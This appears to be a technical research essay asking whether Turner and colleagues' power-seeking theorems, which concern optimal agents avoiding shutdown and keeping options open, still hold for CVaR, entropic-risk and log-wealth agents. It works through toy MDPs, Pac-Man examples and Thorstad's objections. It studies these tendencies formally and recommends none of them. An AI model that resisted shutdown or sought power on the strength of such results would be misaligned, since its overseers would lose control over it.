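# Do Power-Seeking Theorems Hold for Risk-Averse and Ruin-Averse Agents?

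## What are power-seeking theorems, and what does it mean for an agent to be risk-averse?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an agent (anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal) will tend to do when its goal is unspecified. They formalize the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists three other works of this kind, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, by Turner and Tadepalli, and by Krakovna and Kramar.

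Unlike many decision-makers, the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems judge a gamble only by its average payoff. People who buy fire insurance, for example, lose money on average but buy it because an uninsured fire would be so bad. No published proof seems to settle whether the theorems still hold for such risk-averse agents, or whether caution would make them value keeping their options open more or less.

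### A fork with a shutdown state

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and probabilities that each action will lead to particular next states. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Turner and colleagues use policies that fix one action per state, though a policy can also depend on the full history or choose at random. The return is the total reward along one run through the MDP, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1.

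Suppose an agent at a starting state has two actions. "Stop" leads to shutdown, a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads back to it. "Go" leads to a hallway, where the agent picks one of three rooms, A, B or C, and then stays in it permanently. The start and the hallway give no reward. Shutdown gives a reward of 3 per step, room A gives 1, B gives 2 and C gives 4. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step from the first step onwards adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so stopping has a return of 27. The agent reaches a room one step later, so a reward of 1 per step there adds up to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The returns are therefore 8.1 for A, 16.2 for B and 32.4 for C, and the optimal policy is to go and then choose C.

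The shutdown state can have a reward of 3 per step because Turner and colleagues' formalism treats shutdown like any other state, and a reward function may assign any number to it. A goal that favours being switched off is therefore as easy to write down as one that does not. Other authors fix the reward of the final state at zero. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, by Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, does this and notes that the final state is then something to avoid if all other rewards are positive, and a goal to reach if all of them are negative. Under that convention, whether an agent avoids shutdown depends largely on the signs of the rewards, whereas the power-seeking theorems attribute it to the layout of the environment.

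### What the theorems claim

There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Stopping is optimal only in the 6 assignments that give shutdown the 4, because a 3 at shutdown is worth 27 and a 4 in one of the rooms is worth 32.4. In the other 18, the agent does better to go on. The hallway is an option-rich state, one from which the agent can choose among many different futures. Most assignments favour it because it leads to three of the four end states, and one of those three usually has the 4.

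Turner and colleagues' theorems generalise this count. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards over the states. In many MDPs, if an option-rich part of the environment contains a relabelled copy of an option-poor part, then at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the richer part as favour the poorer one. The proofs assume that the agent maximises expected discounted reward, or average reward per step in the limiting case where γ = 1.

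Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how much such a count reveals about real agents. He objects that an agent maximises the reward function it has, not rearrangements of it, so a majority among the rearrangements is little direct evidence of what the agent will do. He also constructs an environment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each standing for something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either this gives an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements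 are not all equally likely in practice.

These are fair objections about how to interpret the count. Risk aversion might change the count itself, because a risk-averse agent does not maximise expected reward.

### Three ways to be risk-averse

When the environment contains chance, a policy's return is random and has a probability distribution. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, but an agent can instead maximise some other function of the distribution (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*). An agent is risk-averse if it values a gamble at less than the gamble's mean. For example, a 5% chance of 1,000 has the same mean as a sure 50, but most people take the sure 50 (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*).

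Three risk-averse objectives matter here. X denotes the random return, and the test case is an even chance of 100 or 0, which has a mean of 50.

**CVaR** (conditional value at risk) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ q(u) du

Here q(u) is the u-quantile, the value that X stays at or below with probability u. The worst half of the test gamble's outcomes are all zeros, so CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. At level 0.75, the worst three quarters include all of the zeros and half of the hundreds, so CVaR rises to 33.3. CVaR equals the mean at level 1 and approaches the worst case as the level falls to 0. Conventions differ between authors, which makes this literature easy to misread. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the definition given here, whereas Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define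 CVaR as a loss, with the sign reversed.

The **entropic risk objective** is the sure return that an agent with exponential utility finds as good as the gamble:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

The coefficient β > 0 sets how cautious the agent is. With β = 0.01, the test gamble is worth −100 × ln(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5), or about 38. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for small β the formula is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The test gamble has a variance of 2,500, so this approximation gives 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. Su and colleagues note that the objective approaches the mean as β shrinks to zero and the worst case as β grows without bound.

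The **log-wealth objective** is the expected logarithm of wealth. To compare it with the other two, one can turn it into a sure gain by means of what Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call the certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same expected utility as the gamble. For an agent that starts with wealth w, it is

exp(E[ln(w + X)]) − w

With w = 10, the test gamble leaves the agent with 110 or 10. The geometric mean of these is √1,100, about 33.2, so to a log-wealth agent the gamble is worth a sure gain of about 23. When gains multiply from round to round, maximizing expected log-wealth maximizes the typical growth factor rather than the mean factor. For example, a gamble that multiplies wealth by 11 or by 1 with even odds has a mean factor of 6, but over many independent rounds wealth typically grows by a factor of √11, about 3.3, per round. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a log-wealth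 agent refuses any gamble with a chance of ruin, however small, whenever it has an alternative without one.

The three objectives respond differently when the stakes change. The table adds two variants of the test gamble, one with ten times the prize and one with a guaranteed 50 added to every outcome.

| Objective | 100 or 0 | 1,000 or 0 | 150 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| CVaR, level 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
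| Entropic, coefficient 0.01 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 88.0 |
| Log-wealth, starting wealth 10 | 23.2 | 90.5 | 88.0 |

Multiply every payoff by ten and CVaR also multiplies by ten (here, zero stays zero). This is one of the properties that make CVaR a coherent risk measure; the others, in the definition that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives, are monotonicity, concavity, and the property that a sure gain of c adds exactly c to the value. The entropic objective lacks the scaling property. At β = 0.01 an even chance of any prize whatever, with nothing otherwise, is worth less than 100 × ln 2, about 69.3, so rewards measured in different units can turn a mildly cautious agent into an extremely cautious one. Log-wealth fails on the sure gain instead. An extra 50 in both outcomes raises the value of the gamble by about 65, because a richer agent minds the same spread less. (That the two 88.0s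 agree is a coincidence.)

### Law-invariant and monotone objectives

For all their differences, these objectives have two properties in common with the plain mean, and the later arguments lean on both.

An objective is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the return. A bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads has the same distribution as one that pays 100 on tails, so a law-invariant agent values them equally. An objective is monotone if, whenever one return is always at least as high as another, it values the first at least as highly. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, state both definitions and note that the expectation, CVaR and the entropic measure satisfy them. Log-wealth does too, as long as wealth stays positive, because it depends only on the distribution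 of X and the logarithm is increasing.

Not every risk-averse objective is both monotone and law-invariant. An agent that maximises the mean minus 0.025 times the variance values the test gamble at 50 − 62.5 = −12.5, so it prefers a sure 0 to a gamble whose outcome is never below 0. Its objective is law-invariant but not monotone. Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every time step, is monotone, but Su and colleagues class it as not law-invariant and warn that its value depends on the order in which rewards arrive.

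Law-invariance matters for the theorems because their proofs relabel states. If the rewards move with the labels, the distribution of the return stays the same, and so does the value of a law-invariant objective.

### Chance and choice

In the fork, the agent decides which room it ends up in. Now suppose the hallway has a trapdoor that drops the agent into A, B or C with equal probability. The same three rooms are reachable, but the environment determines which one the agent enters. Much of the argument depends on this distinction between chance (what the environment determines) and choice (what the agent decides).

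With the original rewards, going on through the trapdoor has an expected return of 8.1 × (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 18.9. Stopping still returns 27, so an agent that maximises expected reward now prefers shutdown. With the trapdoor, 12 of the 24 possible deals of the numbers 1 to 4 favour stopping and 12 favour going on. The earlier majority of 18 to 6 has disappeared, although the map of reachable states looks the same. An agent that maximises CVaR at level ⅓ judges the trapdoor by the worst room alone, so it prefers going on in only 6 of the 24 deals.

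In the version with a real choice, the same CVaR agent behaves exactly like the risk-neutral one. Having many options does not in itself create risk, because each return is certain once the agent has chosen a room. CVaR, the entropic objective and log-wealth (assuming some positive starting wealth) all rank a larger certain return above a smaller one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves a more general counterpart to the even split. He considers an agent that faces a single decision and whose desires are drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however much each leaves to chance. With three or more acts, some can be more likely to be chosen than others. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how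 little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.58 for an even three-way lottery. A lottery over many outcomes averages liked and disliked ones, so it tends to land in the middle of the agent's ranking, while a certain outcome can rank anywhere, including first. The differences need not be large. In one of his examples, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

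Gallow's agents maximise expected utility, so their bias against leaving things to chance is not a sign of risk aversion. Any effect of risk aversion would be in addition to this bias. For decisions in several stages, he also finds a bias towards acts that leave them more choices later, which he distinguishes from a bias towards survival or power in the everyday sense.

### Risk about outcomes and uncertainty about goals

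The trapdoor is a risk even for an agent that knows what it wants. *R2L* (2025) divides risks like this into randomness in the process itself and uncertainty about the true state of the world. Benyamine and colleagues study a case of the second kind. They treat the transition probabilities as unknown and the rewards as given, then apply a risk measure to the expected return across the possible models. In both cases, the goal is fixed and the uncertainty is about what will happen.

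The power-seeking theorems involve a different uncertainty, about which reward function the agent has. Turner and colleagues introduce it by describing an observer who expects someone to deploy a system in a known environment but does not know exactly what the system will optimise. POWER, their measure of a state's power, accordingly averages over reward functions. They add that their results also apply when the reward function is known, because the theorems count rearrangements of that function either way.

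In the original fork, where the agent chooses its room, the observer's uncertainty about the rewards creates no risk for the agent. Suppose an observer regards all 24 deals as equally likely. An agent that lands in shutdown then gets a return of 9, 18, 27 or 36, with a mean of 22.5. An agent that reaches the hallway and picks the best room gets 32.4 in three quarters of the deals and 24.3 in the rest, with a mean of about 30.4. An observer who dislikes uncertainty could apply CVaR at level ¼ and compare 9 with 24.3, which widens the hallway's advantage. But in each deal the agent knows its own rewards and faces no gamble, so it would act the same way whether it maximised the mean, CVaR or the entropic objective.

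## What do the theorems prove, and where do they use expected reward?

In the fork, the majority of 18 deals to 6 came from working out every return. Turner and colleagues reach the same kind of conclusion for whole classes of environments without calculating individual returns. They describe each policy by how long it spends in each state, then show that swapping the labels on states turns a reward function that favours the poorer set of options into one that favours the richer set. Their description of policies depends essentially on expected reward, while the swapping argument barely uses it.

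### Visit distributions

A policy's visit distribution is a list with one number per state, the expected discounted time that the policy spends there:

f = E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other. In the fork with γ = 0.9, the discounted totals for stopping are 1 for the start and 9 for shutdown. For going on to room A, they are 1 for the start, 0.9 for the hallway and 8.1 for A. The totals always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, because step t adds γᵗ under every policy.

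If r lists the reward of each state, a policy's value is

V = f · r

A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its list, each multiplied by the reward of its state. Shutdown with a reward of 3 has a value of 9 × 3 = 27, as before. Value is therefore linear in the rewards, and choosing an optimal policy means choosing the list with the highest value from a finite set.

The formula holds only for the expected return, because f averages over chance outcomes. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in room A or room B, and at each later step the agent can stay put or toss again. One policy always stays and another always tosses. With γ = 0.9, f is 1 for the start and 4.5 for each room under both policies. If each step in B gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, both policies have a mean return of 4.5. But the return from always staying is either 0 or 9, with a standard deviation of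 4.5, while the return from always tossing clusters around 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 assigns a value of 0 to always staying and prefers to keep tossing. The visit distributions can't explain this preference, because they are identical.

### POWER

POWER, the measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve, builds on the same value function:

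POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the optimal value from state s under reward function R, and the expectation is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the measure bounded as γ approaches 1.

Over the 24 deals of the fork, shutdown has a POWER of 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The hallway has a POWER of 3.75, because the best of its three rooms has the 4 in three quarters of the deals and the 3 in the rest. With the trapdoor, the hallway's POWER falls to 2.5, the same as shutdown's, because a variety of outcomes raises POWER only when the agent can control which one it gets.

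The definition contains two averages. V* averages over chance events in the environment, and a risk-averse agent would replace it with another objective. The outer average is over the goals the agent might have, so it doesn't concern risk.

Even for a risk-neutral agent, the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment with independent, uniformly distributed rewards in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal two thirds of the time. This can happen because POWER averages how much the agent can get, while the probability of being optimal counts how often an action is best.

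### Copies, orbits and Proposition 6.9

One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The relabelling may only swap separate pairs of states and must leave the rest unchanged.

"Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, within each orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. Ties count for neither. An even split meets this definition, so "most" is a weaker claim here than in ordinary English. Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case.

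Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, at a state s. Suppose the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after b. Then:

- If the agent cannot get back to s after taking b, action a leads on average to at least as much POWER as b, for most distributions over reward functions.
- If s gives access to the states behind a and b only through those two actions (or others with identical effects), then a is optimal at least as often as b, for most distributions.

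Both parts hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If a also offers an option beyond the copy that is the unique best choice for some reward function, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1, some orbits favour a by a strict majority, so not every orbit is a tie.

The original fork does not meet the copy condition because reaching a room takes an extra step through the hallway. Stopping has two non-zero entries, 1 and 9, while each room has three, 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. With γ = 0.5, the extra step halves a room's value relative to shutdown, so 12 of the 24 deals favour stopping, 6 favour going on and 6 are ties. These deals keep the rewards at the start and the hallway at zero, so they are only part of a full orbit, which would move those rewards as well. Adding a one-step lobby in front of shutdown restores the symmetry. Swapping the lobby with the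 hallway and shutdown with room A then produces a copy, and the majority of 18 to 6 holds for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely have symmetries this exact. Chance makes it even harder to match visit distributions. In the version with the trapdoor, going on has only one visit distribution, with 2.7 in each of the three rooms. No relabelling of shutdown matches it, even with the lobby in place.

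### The results for average reward

The results about shutdown avoid the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise average reward per step in the long run. Rewards received on the way to a final state don't change this average. A policy affects it only through the recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the limit. The fork has four of these distributions, one for staying permanently in each end state, and the delay in the hallway doesn't affect them.

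Theorem 6.13 compares two sets, D and D′, of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the potentially best distributions outside both sets share no states with the distributions in D or D′. Then for most reward functions, D contains an optimal distribution at least as often as D′ does.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can also remain forever in a second state, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up outside the first state at least as often as in it. With a third such state, some orbits have a strict majority for ending up outside the first. The corollary covers the original fork and is the basis for the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

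It does not describe the route. A robot may well pass through the middle of a room on its way to where it settles. Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave it, so an agent that aims to end up elsewhere has to avoid it.

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 are proved only for average reward, where γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict difference in POWER survives for patient agents who discount a little. They leave to future work whether the result about optimal actions also extends to these agents. The finding that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is therefore less general than the finding about keeping options open, which holds for any level of patience but has stricter requirements on the environment.

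### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Assume that these three outcomes are the only ones and that he can bring about any of them with certainty. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

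| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Four of the six utility assignments favour survival. Swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's turns an assignment that favours death into one that favours survival. With utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0) or (0, 5, 10), and (10, 0, 5) becomes (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10). These four results are all different, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

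### Retargetability

The pairing does not depend on Pac-Man being a maximiser, and Turner and Tadepalli build their generalisation on this. They describe an agent by a decision rule with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a utility function. The rule gives the probability that the agent picks an outcome from any given set.

A rule is retargetable from set A to set B if some permutation turns every parameter θ that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-retargetable if n permutations all do this and never produce the same new parameter twice. By Theorem 3.6, every orbit of an n-retargetable rule has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. This settles a question that Turner and colleagues left open in 2021, when they could show only that at least as many parameters favour the larger set as the smaller one. They had conjectured that if one set had 500 times as many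 options as the other, at least 500 times as many parameters would favour it.

Some rules fail the test. An agent that always chooses death, whatever θ may be, is not retargetable.

Proposition A.11 lists seven rules that pass whenever B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. For each rule, the table shows how many of the six Pac-Man assignments make survival more probable than death, equally probable or less probable.

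| Decision rule | Survival | Tie | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest expected utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among the options tied for highest | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the option with the lowest expected utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann: probability grows exponentially with expected utility (temperature 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Draw k options at random and take the best (k = 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
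| Satisfice: choose at random among options above a threshold (3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilise: choose at random from the top fraction q (q = 2/3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that minimises utility avoids the ghost as often as one that maximises it, because death is as unlikely to be the worst of the three outcomes as the best. The satisficer and the quantiliser never favour death, but they are usually indifferent between death and survival. In every row, the agent favours survival at least twice as often as death.

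Theorem A.13 covers all such rules. It applies to any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities. When the theorem is applied to MDPs, the options are visit distributions and the utilities are rewards. This class of rules is wide, but it excludes CVaR applied to the return. As in the repeated coin toss, two policies can have the same expected reward under every reward function and still differ in CVaR.

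### Which steps need the expectation

The core of the proof is short. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent picks something from the set X, and let φ be a swap of labels that carries A into part of B. Suppose θ favours A. Then

p(A | φθ) ≤ p(B | θ) < p(A | θ) ≤ p(B | φθ)

so the relabelled parameter φθ favours B. The strict inequality in the middle is just the assumption that θ favours A. The inequality on the right combines two facts. Relabelling the options and the parameter together leaves the probability unchanged, and the relabelled A lies inside B, which the agent must pick with at least as high a probability as any of its parts. The inequality on the left follows in the same way, because φ undoes itself.

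Lemma B.7 states the general conditions for this argument, and Lemma B.9 reduces them to two requirements on the rule. The rule must be symmetric under relabelling, and it must give a set of options at least as much probability as any of its subsets. (This second requirement is monotonicity in the set of options, which is different from the monotonicity of a risk measure.) Neither requirement involves expected utility. When there are several copies, each swap must also leave the other copies in place to prevent double counting.

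Expected utility comes in only afterwards, in Lemma B.11, to show that a particular rule has the symmetry. An expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so reordering both lists in the same way does not change it.

| Step | Does it need the expected return? |
|---|---|
| Summarising a policy by its visit distribution | Yes |
| Writing value as f · r | Yes |
| Discarding visit distributions that are never uniquely optimal | Yes, it compares values of f · r |
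| POWER | Yes, inside V*; the outer average is over goals |
| Finding a copy | No, though what Turner and colleagues copy is a visit distribution |
| Pairing parameters (Lemmas B.7 and B.9) | No, only relabelling symmetry and monotonicity in the set of options |
| Showing that a rule has the symmetry (Lemma B.11) | Yes, for the rules that it covers |
| Averaging over utility functions (Lemma B.5) | No, this average concerns the observer's uncertainty |

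An extension to risk-averse agents can therefore keep the counting as it is, but it has to replace the visit distribution with something that preserves the distribution of the return. It then has to prove the symmetry that Lemma B.11 supplies in a different way.

### Does "most" mean "probably"?

Designers do not pick among rearrangements of a reward function at random, so counting them does not by itself predict what any agent will do. Turner and colleagues grant this but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also assume optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, whereas trained policies are rarely optimal and in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. The argument from retargetability does not require optimality, but Turner and Tadepalli caution that training on a reward need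 not produce a policy that pursues that reward.

The count also depends on what one permutes. In another example, based on the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that four of the player's five actions are fatal. If the parameter assigns rewards to actions, most permutations favour a fatal one, but if it assigns rewards to eventual outcomes, most favour the action that keeps the player alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over outcomes as more useful and more worrying. That seems right for systems that people build to achieve results, but it is a judgement about those systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

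Thorstad presses the objection furthest. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* credits him with arguing in 2024 that the formal results do not show what they are claimed to show. His 2026 paper examines how one might get from a count to a prediction, and suggests that the most natural way is to appeal to luck. On this argument, an agent that wants to be shut down could easily have had rearranged values that made it resist, so people who train many agents should expect many that resist.

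He disputes the word "easily". He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values is mathematically possible, but nothing about his upbringing brought him close to having the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. The example is especially awkward for Theorem 3.6, because the majority in that theorem grows with the number of copies.

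Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of training offers a partial reply. Developers want algorithms that they can use for many different tasks, so useful algorithms will tend to be retargetable. In Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whichever items the reward favours, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be retargeted this way. Turner and Tadepalli call the wider pattern speculation. Even if it holds, it shows only that a training process could produce many different goals, while Thorstad's complaint is about how likely each goal is.

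*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers a more direct reply by stating when a count does become a probability. It defines a random agent as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution with three properties:

- Every rearrangement of a utility function is as likely as the original.
- No region of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

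The conditions describe an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. For such an observer, Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3.

The paper then compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes that they make available. A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position whose lotteries strictly include those of the alternative. It is almost certain to do so if the alternative's lotteries lie entirely in the interior of the larger set, meaning that the larger set extends beyond them in every direction. If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set, but the probabilities may be evenly split. If the copy lies in the interior, the agent is again more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set.

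Many pairs of positions have no such ranking. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then face even odds between the other two. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having gets 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second. Which preference is more common depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. The paper concludes that power may have little predictive value in a world where nobody can get much of it, and more where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

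Its reply to Thorstad is therefore conditional on knowing nothing about the agent. Symmetry is a reasonable starting point in that case, but the paper does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random. Training provides evidence about those goals, and Thorstad is right that, given such evidence, the count alone doesn't determine how probable resistance is.

He has a separate objection, which would hold even if the probability were perfect. POWER is the ability to achieve many goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also find it useful. The wider argument about catastrophic risk requires a tendency to disempower humanity, which goes further than a tendency to avoid shutdown or keep options open.

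These objections apply whatever the agent's attitude to risk, so they apply to a CVaR maximiser as much as to a risk-neutral agent. Unequal weights on goals, Thorstad's point about luck, his Dreamland environment and the difference between POWER and domination all concern which goals agents have or what power means. In the Pac-Man example, as in the original fork, the numbers are also the same for both agents.

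*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adopts expected utility as the standard account of rational choice, though it questions the common argument that optimisation must produce agents that maximise it. One of its conclusions depends heavily on this assumption. If a position expands the agent's reach in every direction, a random agent will almost surely accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. The paper assumes bounded utilities, so a small enough risk is always worth taking. A log-wealth agent would refuse even a tiny risk if the bad outcome were ruin.

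## Do the theorems hold for log-wealth, entropic-risk and CVaR objectives?

The theorems hold for all three objectives, but stochastic environments must meet a stricter condition. The branch with more options has to contain a copy of the other branch's trajectory distributions, which are the probabilities that policies give to whole runs. A copy of its visit distributions is no longer enough, except in one special case for log-wealth. These results assume that the agent fixes its plan at the start, since re-planning along the way raises separate problems.

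A literature search in October 2026 found no published proof extending the theorems to these objectives, though the search was not exhaustive. Thorstad's list of follow-ups to the 2021 theorems includes the works already mentioned and a 2020 paper by Turner and Schneider, and he describes none of them as dealing with risk aversion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and small gridworlds. Risk-averse objectives are not on the list. The nearest generalisation is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which replaces MDPs with decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes, but still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs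 to be risk-averse about resources because such an AI might accept payment instead of rebelling. Whether to train AIs this way is a different question from how many goals favour keeping options open.

The argument below therefore combines published lemmas with some new steps, and the counts in the examples are new calculations.

### Environments without chance

If every action has a certain result, a policy that doesn't randomise has a certain return. CVaR and the entropic objective both equal that return, and log-wealth rises with it, so all three rank these policies in the same order as expected reward, as they did in the fork.

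An agent with a monotone objective gains nothing by randomising between two policies with certain returns, because its return is never higher than that of the better policy.

Every theorem from the previous section then carries over. The optimal action for each reward function doesn't change, so the counts within each orbit don't change either. POWER also stays the same if one measures the optimal value by its certainty equivalent. The result also extends to agents that don't maximise. Without chance, a policy's CVaR is its visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, so Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli covers a satisficer that picks at random among policies with a CVaR above some threshold.

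Most of the examples people use to explain the theorems fall under this deterministic case. Turner and colleagues prove their results for stochastic environments, but they chose a deterministic case study for clarity. Pac-Man's choice between the ghost and the fruit is also deterministic, at least in the simplified version.

### Log-wealth when gains multiply

Log-wealth has a second easy case, which does allow chance. Suppose that each state s multiplies the agent's wealth by a positive factor g(s). An agent that starts with wealth w has, after T steps,

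W = w · g(s₁) · g(s₂) · … · g(s_T)

ln W = ln w + ln g(s₁) + ln g(s₂) + … + ln g(s_T)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the reward of each state is r(s) = ln g(s), then maximising expected log-wealth is the same as maximising expected total reward in an ordinary MDP. The expected growth rate per step is the expected average reward. With a discount factor γ, the expected discounted sum is the expected total reward when the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step.

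Rearranging the growth factors over the states rearranges their logarithms in the same way, so the orbits match one to one. The theorems therefore apply with no change to their conditions, and copies of visit distributions are enough. (A growth factor of zero would have a logarithm of minus infinity, which no ordinary reward function allows, so ruin needs separate treatment.)

The log-wealth agent may still choose differently from one that maximises expected wealth. Suppose it can either stay in a steady state or enter a casino, where a fair coin at every step sends it to one of two rooms. The steady state and the two rooms each multiply wealth by a different factor per step, and the three factors are 1.5, 1 and 0.6. If the steady state has the factor 1, the casino multiplies wealth by 1.05 per step on average. But its typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9, about 0.95, so the log-wealth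 agent stays out. Over the six ways to assign the factors, the log-wealth agent prefers the steady state in four, whereas an agent that maximises expected wealth prefers the casino in four. The theorems constrain both agents only where the environment has the right symmetry, and they don't apply here because neither option contains a copy of the other.

Oddly, the agent that maximises expected wealth is the one that the published theorems for MDPs do not cover here, because its objective is the expectation of a product, which does not generally split into a sum of rewards for each state.

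Log-wealth's reputation for caution also needs a qualification. The casino tosses the coin at every step, so over a long run almost every gambler's wealth grows at the average logarithmic rate. If a single toss instead puts the agent in one room permanently, wealth is multiplied by 1.5 per step in half the runs and by 0.6 in the other half, and no run grows at the average rate. The log-wealth agent values both versions equally because the expected logarithm of wealth is the same.

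### Expected utility over whole runs

If gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it, the agent maximises the expectation of ln(w + G), where G is the return. That expectation no longer splits into a sum over states, and neither does the entropic objective. The entropic formula takes the logarithm of the expectation of exp(−βG) and divides it by −β, so maximising it means maximising the expectation of −exp(−βG).

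Log-wealth and entropic-risk objectives are expected utilities, with whole trajectories as the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly allow outcomes to be trajectories, so Theorem A.13 applies. The difficulty is that its orbits contain every rearrangement of the utilities over trajectories, and many of these do not correspond to any reward function over states.

For example, suppose a run lasts two steps, each spent in state x or state y, with no discounting. If x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of 3, the runs xx, xy, yx and yy have returns of 2, 4, 4 and 6. Theorem A.13 would also count the goal that swaps the utilities of xx and xy. That goal gives xy and yx different utilities, which no reward function over states can do, since both runs visit each state once. To extend the original theorems, one has to rearrange the rewards of states and then compute the utilities of runs from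 them.

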